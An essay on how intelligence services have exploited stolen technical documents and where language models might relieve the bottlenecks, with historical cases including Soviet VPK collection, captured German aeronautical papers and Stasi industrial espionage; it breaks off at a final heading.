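# Using language models to analyse large collections of stolen technical documents

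## What does exploiting a stolen document involve?

Spies and hackers often steal far more technical documents than the organisations behind them can use. Intelligence services use the term "exploitation" for turning a collected document into something its new holder can act on, such as a design choice or a finished intelligence report. This has traditionally needed people who could read the language, understand the engineering and find the right page among thousands. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text, can now do part of this work by reading, translating and summarising documents. How much this helps a thief depends on which steps were difficult before, and the easiest way to see the possible difficulties is to follow one document from theft to use.

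### One report, six stages

In this invented example, an engine maker has written a forty-page report in German on how a new turbine blade held up over several hundred hours in a test rig. Such blades spin in the hottest part of a jet engine, and manufacturers cast the best of them as a single crystal of metal so that they resist heat and stretch less under load. A rival country wants the report, but none of its blade designers reads German.

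The first step is to collect the document. An insider may photograph the pages, or a hacker may copy the file along with thousands of others, producing an archive, a large mixed body of reports, drawings, code and messages. Some thieves take whatever they can reach, while others work from a collection requirement, a written request in which an engineer or ministry tells an intelligence service what to obtain. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) describes Chinese defence research organisations supplying technical targets to the units that collect, but adds that little is known about how the requests reach those units.

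Processing makes the report readable. Staff copy it, run text recognition on the scanned pages, then translate and index the text. AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, described an exploitation system with the same steps, in which people screened and annotated the output. The work is clerical, but mistakes are passed on to later readers. If text recognition turns 1,100 degrees into 1,700 in a table, every later reader will think the blade runs 600 degrees hotter than it does.

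Triage means sorting documents by likely value before anyone studies them closely. *Standing Operating Procedures* (2005), from the Combined Media Processing Center-Qatar, a US military centre for captured Iraqi files, calls it the most critical step in the centre's process. Linguists there sorted every paper document before it was scanned, following guidelines that analysts had drawn up. Priority files went first, files of some value went second, and items such as ordinary newspapers went no further. Triage can also come after some processing. The centre copied hard drives and searched them for 1,806 English and Arabic keywords before a linguist saw the files. The Allied search of German industry after 1945 needed triage on a larger scale. The American programme alone screened about 3 billion pages, according to the historian Douglas O'Reagan.

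If the blade report is kept after sorting, it goes to a metallurgist. In People's Daily Online's *China pushes superalloy R&D for aircraft engines* (2026), the Chinese materials researcher Li Jiarong explains that engineers developing these alloys have to trade high-temperature strength against density, cost, castability and compatibility with coatings. An alloy used at sea must resist salt and sulphur, while one for a small drone has to be light and cheap. A disappointing figure in the stolen report might therefore mean a bad alloy, or a good alloy meant for a different engine. A metallurgist can tell which, and will also notice missing information. A test report gives the temperatures a blade survived but may not include how the foundry cast it.

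The findings must reach someone who can use them, and this step often fails. After the Second World War, the British Intelligence Objectives Sub-committee (BIOS) sent investigators through German factories and shipped their reports to libraries in industrial cities. O'Reagan, in *British Postwar Scientific Exploitation, Intellectual Property Law, and Tacit Knowledge*, found that some of those libraries asked for fewer copies because they lacked the demand and the shelf space. The head of BIOS warned in October 1946 that smaller firms would ignore the material unless someone brought it "pretty forcibly to their notice". The government wanted people to read these reports, but a service that has stolen a secret usually wants to hide the theft, which limits whom it can tell.

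In the last stage, application, a laboratory casts trial blades, tests them and adjusts the recipe when some crack. This takes furnaces, test rigs and experienced staff, and it is the only stage at which the theft changes what the rival can build.

### What governments count as exploitation

The US government calls the middle of this chain document and media exploitation, or DOMEX. ODNI's *Document and Media Exploitation* (2007), a directive from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, defines DOMEX as the processing, translation, analysis and dissemination of collected paper documents and electronic media. The material must be under the government's physical control and not publicly available. The definition excludes the handling of documents during collection, initial review and inventory. It also ends at dissemination, so DOMEX is finished once the product reaches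 a reader, whether or not anyone builds anything from it. The Federation of American Scientists keeps a list of directives, with entries as late as December 2024, that shows no sign that the government has withdrawn this one.

China's official model for foreign technology has four stages, according to Cheung and colleagues: introduction, digestion, assimilation and "re-innovation", which results in a product China can call its own. Everything the Americans count as DOMEX would fit within the first two stages.

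The difference affects how to read official statistics. The Qatar centre opened in May 2003 with about 12 people. It reported 10.5 million pages "exploited" by January 2004 and more than 114 million by September 2005, when it had about 1,000 staff. Between those two dates it processed some five million pages a month, or over 5,000 for each employee even if it had been at full strength throughout, which is faster than anyone can translate. Linguists sorted the files, translators summarised those that passed, and full translations followed only when an analyst asked for one. The number of pages exploited in the stricter sense, in which the new holder can act on the result, must have been far smaller, but Combined Media Processing Center-Qatar gives no figure for it.

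### Why technical documents are harder

Most of the files in Qatar concerned a government and the people in it. Linguists could sort them because a fluent reader can see that a list of names or an order to move troops might matter, but the same reader would struggle to rank two reports on blade cooling. American officials faced this problem with the German aeronautical papers they seized in 1945, and part of their solution was to have industry translate them. The Hoover Institution's *United States Army Air Forces, Air Matériel Command T-2, Air Documents Division*, an archive of the translations, lists aircraft companies among the translators, especially Lockheed.

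Technical papers are also hard to understand on their own. The blade report will identify the alloy by an internal code, the shape by a drawing number and the procedure by a company standard, because the author expected colleagues to have the other documents. A thief who has the report but not the drawing has results for an unknown object. This is one reason archivists put so much work into cataloguing and indexing captured research. The US Army's translation centre at Fort Eustis compiled lists and indexes of the papers from Peenemünde, the German army's rocket research station, which survive in the National Air and Space Museum's *Captured German Documents (World War II)*. At Wright Field in Ohio, according to the unit history *Foreign Technical Division*, staff spent almost two years evaluating, cataloguing, indexing and microfilming 1,500 tons of German aeronautical documents.

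They bothered with papers up to fourteen years old, which suggests that technical documents can stay useful for longer than some other intelligence. The Qatar centre set priorities because some of its intelligence was time-sensitive, and a message about next week's meeting is of little use the week after. An accurate measurement of how an alloy behaves remains accurate even if the engine it was meant for becomes obsolete.

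A great advantage of technical documents is that whoever holds them can test them. Intelligence officers can only check a captured message about a plan against other sources, or wait for events. Col. Joseph Cox of the US Army argued in 2010 that captured papers deserve more trust than interrogations, because their owners never expected to lose them and so had no reason to deceive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Document Exploitation as a New Intelligence Discipline* summarises the case. But an honest author can still be wrong, and a translator can add errors. An engineer can check the blade report for such errors by casting the alloy and testing it in a rig. This is slow and expensive, and it belongs to the application stage, where capacity tends to be scarce.

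### The slowest stage sets the output

A bottleneck is the stage that can handle the fewest documents in a given time, and over the long run it limits the output of the whole chain. If the six stages can handle *c*₁ to *c*₆ documents a month, the long-run output is the smallest of those six numbers.

Suppose 1,000 documents arrive each month, analysts can study 200 of them, and laboratories can apply 50. If analysis became ten times faster, the analysts would have capacity for 2,000 documents a month, so they could study every document that arrives.

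| Documents per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Analysed | 200 | 1,000 |
| Applied | 50 | 50 |
| Left without analysis | 800 | 0 |
| Analysed but not applied | 150 | 950 |

Output has not changed. The neglected documents now wait at the laboratory instead of with the analysts. Had the laboratories been able to apply 500 documents a month, the same improvement would have raised output from 200 to 500, because analysis would have been the bottleneck beforehand. We can therefore learn very little from the speed of a new tool without knowing the capacity of the stages around it.

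This arithmetic leaves out a gain in quality. If 50 of the month's 1,000 documents are worth much more than the rest, and triage is no better than chance, the 200 documents the analysts study will include about ten of the valuable ones. The laboratories will spend the rest of their month on less valuable material. Once the analysts can study all 1,000 documents, the laboratories can work on all 50 valuable ones. This gain is smaller if triage was already good, and there is none if it was perfect.

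The example also ignores that the stages can affect one another. An analyst who finds the record of the engine maker's failed castings saves the laboratory from repeating them, and in that case better analysis raises the figure of 50 itself. Much of the disagreement about AI and stolen archives is about how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

### Three meanings of "unused"

Someone who reports that a stolen document went unused may mean that nobody read it, that someone read it but did not understand it, or that someone understood it but did not apply it. People easily confuse these claims, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

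In the simplest case, nobody has read the document, either because it is still in a box or because nobody on the staff knows the language. More readers would solve this problem.

Adding more readers does not help when they all lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people use but do not write down. O'Reagan cites the historian David Kaiser on Feynman diagrams, the sketches physicists use to organise calculations about particles. In the early Cold War, physicists found it nearly impossible to learn the method from articles, though these were openly published and written for physicists. They had to learn in person from someone who had learned the same way. British chemical manufacturers made a similar complaint about the BIOS reports in 1946, saying that much of the know-how was "impossible to put into words". The Board of Trade, the ministry in charge, agreed that the reports were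 "quite insufficient" for a newcomer to set up and operate a German process. In such cases it is hard to separate failing to understand a document from failing to apply it, since a firm might follow every sentence of a report and still be unable to run the plant.

A legal purchase offers the clearest parallel to a stolen document that is understood but not applied. In 1975 China licensed the Spey, a Rolls-Royce military jet engine. The Chinese manufacturer acquired lathes, milling machines and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for training. It then assembled only ten engines, four of them from parts it had made itself, because it believed it could copy the design by taking a few samples apart. When Rolls-Royce sent advisers, their hosts kept them out of the factory and questioned them at their hotels. The advisers pointed out that a company learns to make engines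 by producing them in series. China did not certify its own version until 2003. Cheung and colleagues blame thin funding, weak political backing and a lack of absorptive capacity, meaning the ability to recognise, assimilate and use knowledge from outside. A thief would normally start from a worse position, with no licence and no trainers.

Some scholars think this last obstacle is growing. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. But in June 2026 Li Jiarong, who works for a subsidiary of the state engine maker, told state media that China was steadily catching up in single-crystal alloys and had come close to the most advanced level in some fields. Li's employer and the choice of outlet are reasons to treat the claim with some caution, and the interview does not reveal how much foreign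 documents contributed. Still, the two accounts are easier to reconcile if difficulty in applying knowledge delays a determined country rather than stopping it.

### A few terms from AI

A language model takes in text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. At 300 words a page, the forty-page blade report comes to 16,000 tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at one time, and a window of a million tokens would hold about sixty such reports. At the same number of words per page, the Qatar archive would run to roughly 46 billion tokens, or 46,000 such windows, so anyone using a model on a whole archive needs a way to choose which pages to give it. An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps with tools such as search and code execution. Given the blade report, an agent could search the archive for the alloy's internal code, open the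 matching drawing and calculate whether the stresses in the report fit the shape of the blade.

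## How much of what spies took was ever used?

The best public count covers the Soviet campaign to acquire Western military technology in the late 1970s and early 1980s. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), Soviet collectors brought home about 100,000 technical documents a year, and military research projects used about 20 per cent of them. The projects also used about half of the 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware that arrived each year, such as circuit testers and vibration controls for aircraft engines. Much of the underlying data came from internal Soviet papers that a KGB officer, code-named Farewell, gave to the West in 1981.

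### Ordering technology from abroad

The Military Industrial Commission (VPK), made up of the top executives of the Soviet arms industry, ran the programme. Engineers in the design bureaus of twelve industries asked for particular Western documents and equipment, and the VPK turned their requests into lists of collection requirements. One entry from the mid-1970s was for technical documentation, dated 1974 or later, on three models of the IBM 370 computer. The Ministry of the Radio Industry had requested it, and the KGB was to get it from IBM. Soviet engineers modelled their own Ryad computer on the IBM 370.

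The VPK kept about half a billion rubles a year, or roughly $1.4 billion in 1980, to buy such items. It approved more than 200,000 rubles, or $560,000, for selected research documents on American missile defence. It divided the requirements among the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU), at least four other Soviet agencies and the services of allied countries such as East Germany.

In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year. Collectors met about a third of them in full or in part, and the rest stayed on the list. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a 1987 review of the same programme by an American expert panel, gives a higher figure, with collectors fully meeting half of all requirements from 1976 to 1980. The two figures are compatible because the first is a yearly rate and the second a five-year total, so collectors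 who failed to find a document in 1977 could still deliver it in 1979.

Deliveries went to the State Committee for Science and Technology, which processed material for the whole programme and monitored how well the defence industries used it. A technical centre under the committee appears to have recorded and evaluated each item before passing it to a ministry. Research institutes and design bureaus then had to report monthly on what they had gained from foreign technology. The VPK compiled the ministries' evaluations into an annual report for the Soviet leadership, with totals for documents, hardware, money saved and requirements met.

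| | Documents | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired, 1976–80 | over 400,000 | over 30,000 |
| Acquired each year, early 1980s | about 100,000 | 6,000–10,000 |
| Share used | about 20% | about 50% |
| Used each year, early 1980s | about 20,000 | 3,000–5,000 |

Soviet projects used a smaller share of the documents than of the equipment, but many more documents in total. About 5,000 military research projects benefited from Western material each year, so the average project used four documents. Cost probably explains much of the difference in the shares. A circuit tester is expensive to buy and awkward to smuggle, so a collector will want to be sure that somebody needs it, whereas an extra document costs almost nothing to copy.

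Some of the unused documents may also have been surplus. If collectors met a third of 3,500 requirements, they delivered about 85 documents for every requirement met. An engineer who asked how a computer's operating system worked might have received a shelf of manuals and needed only two. The rest would count as unused, even though the engineer had everything the project required.

The Soviet documents also came in response to engineers' written requests, which should have made them more likely to be used. If four-fifths of them still went unused, thieves who copy whatever they can reach should expect to use less than a fifth of what they take.

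Since Soviet projects used only 20 per cent of the documents, better analysis could have raised the number in use at most fivefold. The gain in value would probably have been smaller, because engineers presumably chose the more useful documents first. But a few documents can matter far more than the rest. Soviet officials judged only 5 to 10 per cent of the requirements met in 1976–80, or 175 to 350, to be the most significant for military research.

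Soviet engineers used stolen documents on the fire-control radar of the American F-18 fighter as the technical basis for a new radar that could find and attack aircraft flying below the fighter carrying it. They adopted American methods of component design and signal processing, and Soviet officials estimated that the documents had saved five years of development and the equivalent of $55 million. Overlooking one such set of papers would be a greater loss than overlooking thousands of surplus manuals, but counting documents gives them all equal weight.

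### How far to trust the 20 per cent

The Pentagon published these numbers to persuade Western governments and companies to guard their technology more closely, and it warned that the West was "subsidizing the Soviet military buildup". Soviet officials also had a motive to exaggerate because, as the National Academies panel noted, they were reporting on their own programme to their superiors. Both motives would tend to raise the reported figure for use, which makes it easier to believe that most of the documents went unused. The share that made a real difference to a project may have been below 20 per cent.

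On the other hand, people may have read many of the unused documents. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted documents that helped to transfer Western technology into military research projects, but did not explain what qualified. Soviet standards required designers to compare their equipment with foreign counterparts at several stages of development. A designer might read an American radar manual, conclude that the Soviet version was good enough and put the manual back. The designer would have learned something from the manual but might have had no use to report. The 80 per cent is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of documents that nobody read than to an estimate of that share.

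Delay could explain some of the unused material, because a document that arrived in December could hardly have influenced a project by the end of the year. But it cannot explain most of it, unless the Soviets counted only uses in the year of arrival. The share used over the whole of 1976–80 was also about 20 per cent, and by the end of that period the earliest documents had been available for more than four years.

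The Pentagon also concluded that the Soviet Union was far better at assimilating Western technology than the United States had previously believed. This is consistent with a low rate of use, because the intake was so large that a fifth of it was still 20,000 documents a year. These documents reached almost every Soviet military research project. They changed the technical approach of about a hundred projects a year and shortened or eliminated stages of more than a thousand.

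There is less agreement about what the stolen material was worth. Two Soviet ministries reported that it saved them almost half a billion rubles over five years. The Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate such figures, but thought these were conservative. The National Academies panel replied that the United States had no persuasive analysis of how valuable the acquisitions were to Soviet research. It judged that the Soviet Union remained five to ten years behind in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and did not appear to be catching up.

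### 800,000 documents from Germany

A second count of how much was used comes from the American handling of German aeronautical research after 1945. The Americans faced fewer obstacles, because they did not need to hide where the papers came from and could hire some of the people who had written them.

*The Story of the Defense Technical Information Center* (Wallace, 1995) recounts that nearly 1,500 Air Technical Intelligence teams followed the front-line troops into German-held territory. The retreating Germans had told their researchers to destroy their records, but many hid them instead, and the teams found papers in a general's wine cellar and at the bottom of a 1,600-foot mine shaft. They discovered 1,750 tons of reports, and after a first sorting, aircraft carried 250 tons to a new Air Documents Research Center in London.

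The London centre had 25 American scientists and engineers. So much paper arrived that workers shovelled it off the trucks onto scales and recorded its weight instead of counting documents. The staff removed the non-technical material and arranged the rest by the institute or company that produced it. *About DTIC*, a page by the centre's present-day successor, the Defense Technical Information Center, lists three categories of documents: those that might help in the war against Japan, those of immediate intelligence interest and those for future research.

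The staff of 25 sorted four or five tons of documents on an average day. A report of fifty or sixty sheets weighs about 280 grams, so four tons would be around 13,000 reports, or more than 500 per person. They could rarely have read much past the title page.

Translation was also difficult. The translators' command of German varied, and the Nazis had tried to purge the language of foreign words, which confused even Americans who had studied in Germany before the war. Some of the research was so new that English had no terms for it. Kurt Leidecker, a member of the project, compiled a dictionary of German aeronautical terms to help.

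In the autumn of 1945 the work moved to Wright Field in Ohio, where some 800,000 documents had arrived by December. The official tonnages are hard to reconcile with this count. *Foreign Technical Division* gives 1,500 tons, which would make the average document as heavy as a thick book. The number of documents is probably a better guide to the size of the collection than their weight.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one early task for the German scientists and engineers whom the Americans brought to Ohio was to go through the documents and compile a technical library. By November 1947 the staff had reduced the 800,000 documents to about 56,000 German and 3,000 Japanese reports that they considered important, or around 7 per cent. To finish in two years, they had to deal with about 1,600 documents every working day.

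This 7 per cent is the share that survived triage, so it measures something different from the Soviet 20 per cent. Nobody counted how many of the surviving reports an engineer then used. The staff must have looked at the other 93 per cent, at least briefly, to reject them. Still, a low figure is to be expected when collectors empty whole institutes instead of working from a list of requests.

The staff translated very few of the surviving reports into English, choosing ones on high-priority subjects, and usually sent out the others in German. *Preliminary Inventory of the United States Army Air Forces, Air Matériel Command* (Case, Sanchez and Mellinger, 2014) describes the Hoover Institution's set of translations and abstracts, which fills 63 boxes, or about 30 feet of shelf. Even this set includes some untranslated reports. Some effort may have been wasted, since the boxes appear to contain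 two separate translations of one wind-tunnel report on the Messerschmitt Me 328.

### An index too large to use

With so few translations, most American engineers depended on the index to learn what the archive contained. A full set of the index had 300,000 cards, and the staff sent sets to 35 locations. They also printed a catalogue in six volumes, each two inches thick. Wallace records that they distributed hundreds of thousands of reports and microfilms to about 2,500 government agencies and contractors, so there was demand for the material.

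Researchers complained that they received too much information, much of it irrelevant to their work. The staff had time to run only a few searches on request. Aircraft companies found it quicker to send their own people to Ohio to look through the latest documents.

The Air Force and Navy responded with a standard indexing system. In 1947 they hired the Institute of the Aeronautical Sciences, a professional society, to divide aeronautics into subjects. The institute asked 3,000 of its senior members and 2,000 users of the captured documents to name their main specialty. It used the answers to draw up about fifty divisions, such as flight testing. Its staff then visited specialists in each division to agree on narrower sections and subject headings.

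The system matched readers to reports. Researchers registered the sections that covered their work, and engineers assigned sections to every new report. The Central Air Documents Office, which took over the archive in 1948, then announced each report only to readers with a matching section and sufficient security clearance. Leslie Neville, who directed the project, said the aim was to give each research group everything relevant to its field and nothing more.

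Fixed categories made it hard to get reports to the researchers who needed them. Karl Compton, who chaired the government's Research and Development Board, estimated that 80 per cent of all scientific and technical reports had some relevance to aeronautics. A researcher working on wings might therefore need a report filed under materials or medicine.

The clerical work was slow too. Filing the cards for one document took 18 operations. One of the office's copying machines took ten minutes a page, or nearly seven hours for a forty-page report, so staff generally made enlarged prints from microfilm instead.

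In April 1949 the Central Air Documents Office invited about 200 people from government, industry and libraries to a conference, whose proceedings were published as *Problems of Centralized Documentation* (1949). In the foreword, the office's director, Colonel A. A. Arnhym, observed that engineers were using scientific records less as the records became more numerous and specialised. A thorough search had become so slow and expensive that many engineers skipped it and started from scratch, at the risk of repeating someone else's work.

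This makes sense from the engineer's point of view. A search is worthwhile only if the chance of finding a useful report, multiplied by the hours of work the report would save, is greater than the hours the search takes. Suppose a test takes 100 hours to repeat and an eight-hour search has a 10 per cent chance of finding the result. The expected saving is ten hours, so the engineer should search. If the archive doubles in size, the search may take sixteen hours while the chance of success rises only to 12 per cent. The expected saving is then twelve hours, so the engineer should repeat the test.

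Arnhym gave no figures for the decline, and the director of a documentation office had an obvious reason to present documentation as an urgent problem. The explanation is still plausible, and it applies to more than foreign papers. By then the office also held nearly 250,000 American technical reports, written in the engineers' own language and often in their own field. Even reports that engineers could easily understand might go unused because finding the right one took too long.

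### From tons to terabytes

Network theft has since removed most of the physical limits on collection. *APT1* (2013), by the American security company Mandiant, describes a hacking group that the company identified as a unit of the Chinese army. The group stole 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation in ten months, and hundreds of terabytes from at least 141 organisations over several years. It took blueprints, manufacturing processes and test results as well as business plans and executives' email.

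A second case gives a rough way to convert terabytes into pages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) accuses members of the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company, of stealing at least 31.5 terabytes of academic data and intellectual property in a campaign against universities between about 2013 and 2017. When prosecutors brought the first charges, The Washington Times (2018) reported that this was equivalent to 1.5 billion pages. At the same rate, the 6.5 terabytes that the Chinese group took from one organisation would be about 310 million pages.

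If each Soviet document had forty pages, the VPK's collectors would have needed more than 75 years to gather that many. The comparison is approximate because drawings and scanned pages take up far more space than plain text, and a copied network contains many duplicates. Even if nine-tenths of the data were worthless for these reasons, one theft would still match more than seven years of the VPK's collecting.

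Very little is known about what happened to these files afterwards. Mandiant reasoned that such a large operation must employ linguists, as well as industry experts to explain to the hackers what their customers wanted. But its investigators worked from the victims' networks and could not trace the data to the people who read it. Securosis, a security research firm, quotes a passage in which Mandiant acknowledged that it did not know who received the data or how they processed so much of it.

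In its best example of possible use, the group was reading the email of a wholesale supplier's executives when news organisations reported that China had negotiated a price cut of more than 10 per cent with the company. The timing is suggestive, but nobody has shown that the negotiators saw the emails. If they did use them, a few messages about prices would have been enough.

The evidence of use is clearer in the Iranian case, although the charges remain unproven. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that one website sold stolen academic material to Iranian customers, including public universities, while another sold access to university libraries through professors' hacked accounts. Much of this material was journals, theses and electronic books, which publishers and librarians had already catalogued. Customers could ask for the paper they wanted, so the thieves could profit from the collection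 without analysing it. There is no public figure for the share of material from either theft that anyone analysed, and nothing comparable to the VPK's annual reports has come to light.

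## Was a shortage of readers what held the thieves back?

East Germany is the best-documented case of technology theft on a national scale. Its foreign intelligence service kept a computer record of essentially every technical item its spies sent home, and the record survived the collapse of the state. Most of the spies worked in West Germany, so translation, which slowed the Americans in Ohio, was much less of an obstacle. The East and West German economies were also similar enough in structure to compare industry by industry. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) made this comparison in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to find out whether the industries that received more stolen material became more productive.

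### The Stasi's catalogue

The Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, gathered Western technology through a branch of its foreign service called the Sector for Science and Technology. At the end of 1988 the sector had about 260 full-time staff. One department covered energy, biology and chemistry, a second electronics, and a third machine building and goods under Western embargo. A fourth evaluated what the others brought in.

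The sector recorded 189,725 items between 1968 and 1989, according to Glitz and Meyersson's working paper, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017). For each item, a specialist entered the date, the source's code name and a few keywords describing the content. The sector then passed the item to state firms and research institutes that might want it. A specialist could have filed the turbine blade report from the earlier example under "Turbinenschaufel", the German for turbine blade. The online appendix to their later published study lists 57 uses of that keyword.

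The Stasi's evaluators had a modest workload. In 1988, the busiest year, 15,658 items arrived. Many of the 260 staff ran informants instead of reading documents, but even if only one in ten was an evaluator, each would have had two or three items per working day. The Americans who sorted German aeronautical papers in London in 1945 each got through more than 500 reports a day. Some of the Stasi's items were surely long and difficult, but its evaluators had time to read beyond the title page.

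The grades evaluators gave are better evidence that people read the material. In 1980 the Stasi began to rate items from one ("very valuable") to five, and 40.1 per cent of the whole collection has a rating. Almost half of the collection had arrived before the ratings began. The annual totals in the working paper show that about 100,000 items came in from 1980 onwards. If evaluators rated only these new arrivals, they rated about three-quarters of them. Somebody must at least have formed an opinion of a document to rate it, though they may not have studied it closely.

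Finding an item again was probably harder than getting someone to look at it the first time. The evaluators used 143,005 different keywords, and more than two-thirds of these appear only once in the database, so an engineer could not use them to get from one document to another on the same subject. The most common keyword, "Objekt", appears almost 20,000 times, which would have made it useless for narrowing a search. An engineer who wanted papers on turbine blades could get a manageable list, but might miss a relevant document without knowing which word the evaluator had chosen for it.

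### An order for a microchip

Engineers could also order what they needed. On 27 November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German optics and electronics manufacturer, applied for "documents and samples of the 1-megabit chip", a memory chip that stored about a million bits. The historian Kristie Macrakis traced the order through the Stasi's database, and Glitz and Meyersson reproduce her account. In the order number, 51,87,00086, 51 stood for the company, 87 for the year the Stasi was meant to deliver and 86 for the application itself.

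The main deliveries came in 1988, a year late. In May an informant code-named Zelter supplied information on manufacturing highly integrated circuits, and in June a memory chip. In September another informant, Joker, acquired the technology for the 1-megabit chip. The Stasi recorded the order as "partly realized". Robotron, the state computer maker, had placed its own order and also received material.

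A shortage of readers cannot explain much in this case. Biermann's company knew what it wanted and had the specialists to study it. It also had a Stasi branch office on its premises to supply it directly. Collection was the slow step before production, and the first of these deliveries took eighteen months.

Manufacturing was harder still. *Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008) follows the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, a Stasi agent who bought embargoed electronics for East Germany. In 1985 Ronneberger agreed to pay the Japanese company Toshiba 25 million West German marks for the equipment and know-how to make 256-kb memory chips, which held a quarter as much as the chip that Biermann would request. Two years later the CIA exposed Toshiba's sale of advanced lathes to the Soviet Union. Toshiba, afraid of a second scandal, offered to refund 95 per cent of the money if the East Germans destroyed the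 chip designs. In front of Toshiba's representatives, Ronneberger broke copies of the templates and put them in acid, but he kept the originals.

East Germany therefore had the designs, the equipment and help from the people who had developed them. Even so, each 256-kb chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, while similar chips sold in the European Community for the equivalent of 18 to 54 marks. The factories struggled to create sterile production rooms, and bottlenecks in the planned economy delayed supplies. East Germany began to mass-produce 16-bit microprocessors about four and a half years after West Germany and seven and a half years after the United States.

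East Germany also had trouble with older chips. In July 1985 Ronneberger and a colleague negotiated to buy some 50,000 64-kb chips from a South Korean manufacturer, which agreed to print an East German company's name on them. The manufacturer wanted about three marks per chip, roughly half what they cost to make at home. The colleague let slip that the main purpose was to "save face before the Politburo". An industry that could not make 64-kb chips at a competitive price was poorly equipped to use documents about a chip with sixteen times the capacity, however carefully people read them.

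Zatlin concludes that industry largely wasted Ronneberger's efforts, and that possessing Western secrets "was not the same as understanding them". The details of the chip programme suggest that manufacturing was at least as great a problem as understanding. Macrakis also concludes that the Stasi's technical espionage ultimately failed, but gives more weight to secrecy as a cause. She argues that scientific work needs openness, which a spy agency cannot allow, and that East Germany's own research suffered as the state devoted more and more resources to theft.

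### What the stolen material was worth

The economists reached a more favourable conclusion. They divided East German industry into 16 sectors, such as chemicals, textiles and electronics, and used the Stasi's keywords to assign 151,627 items to at least one sector each. An item with keywords from chemistry and microelectronics counted for both.

They then calculated each sector's total factor productivity, which is the part of its output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. If two factories have the same number of workers and the same machines, and one produces twice as much, its total factor productivity is twice as high. The working paper's main equation can be written as follows, where *W* is a sector's productivity in West Germany and *E* its productivity in East Germany:

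change in ln(*W*/*E*) = *ρ*(*S*/*Y*) + *ηP* − *θ* ln(*W*/*E*) + sector effect + year effect + error

The left-hand side is the change in the productivity gap over the next three years. *S* is the number of stolen items the sector received in the previous three years. The equation includes the sector's output, *Y*, because a document should matter more to a small industry than to a large one. *P* is the difference between West and East German patent applications relative to output, which stands in for each side's own research. The equation also includes the initial gap, because industries that are far behind tend to catch up faster. If *ρ* is negative, the gap narrowed after more stolen material arrived.

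The estimate of *ρ* was negative. According to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), a think tank's summary of the published results, a one standard deviation increase in stolen information (a step up of typical size) reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points.

This correlation could be misleading, because the Stasi may have sent more spies into industries that the government expected to do well anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson first looked only at variation from informants who were already active in 1970, before the government could have known which industries would advance in the 1980s. They also looked at what happened when a productive informant stopped reporting, perhaps after retiring or losing a job. Both methods gave larger effects than the simple regression.

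They also checked whether the items East Germany received predicted productivity in 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the Stasi's files, and found no consistent relationship. The thefts had no visible effect on productivity in West Germany either. The productivity gap between the two countries narrowed because of faster growth in the East, as it should have if the documents were responsible.

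Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper put East German productivity in 1989 at about 35 per cent of the West German level, so a reduction of that size would have taken it to about 30 per cent. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), the study estimated the total benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

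The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. With only 16 sectors, a few unusual industries can make a result look more precise than it is, so the economists also used a method designed for small numbers of groups. In the working paper, the main result for total factor productivity held up. In the published study's appendix, the results for output per worker, a simpler measure, were weaker. If espionage had done nothing, chance would have produced an effect at least as strong about one time in eight. When Glitz and Meyersson used one-year periods instead of three-year ones, the method that relied on departing informants gave the opposite sign, but the departures then predicted the flow of information so poorly that this result means little.

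### Gains inside a widening gap

The historians and the economists disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and the electronics sector shows why. It was the Stasi's main target, and most of Zatlin's evidence concerns it. The working paper reports how far West German productivity in electronics exceeded East German productivity, and these figures can be inverted to give the East German level as a share of the West German one.

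| Electronics sector | East German productivity as a share of West German |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 21% |
| 1989 | 19% |
| 1989, estimated without espionage | 15% |

Zatlin is right that espionage did not help East Germany to catch up in electronics, because the country fell further behind. If the economists' estimate is sound, it would have fallen even further behind without espionage. The published study's overall estimate is larger than the working paper's, so the figure of 15 per cent may understate how much the stolen material contributed.

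Other industries also benefited from the thefts. The estimated effect in the working paper shrinks only slightly when the electronics sector is left out. The American Economic Association reproduces a chart in which East German production of polyester fibre and polyester silk rises and falls with the number of stolen items on those subjects. The chart cannot show which came first, since a company planning to expand its polyester production would have had a reason to ask for polyester documents. But East German industry could make polyester in quantity, which it could not do with advanced memory chips.

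Patent data also support Macrakis's argument that theft displaced research. East German industries that received more stolen material later applied for fewer patents. Part of this difference may not reflect less research, because a firm can hardly patent a process it has copied from the patent's owner. The working paper accounts for displaced research when it estimates what would have happened without espionage, and still finds a benefit from espionage.

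Macrakis welcomed the working paper when it came out. Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off—Until it Backfired* (2017) quotes her as saying that the economists had "basically quantified" her own qualitative findings. She thought the next step was to examine how individual firms had used what they received. The disagreement is instead about whether the programme was worth it. East Germany spent 14 billion West German marks on microelectronics, and a document that saved years of research was still a poor bargain if it encouraged the government to build an industry that could not compete.

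### Other reasons a document goes unused

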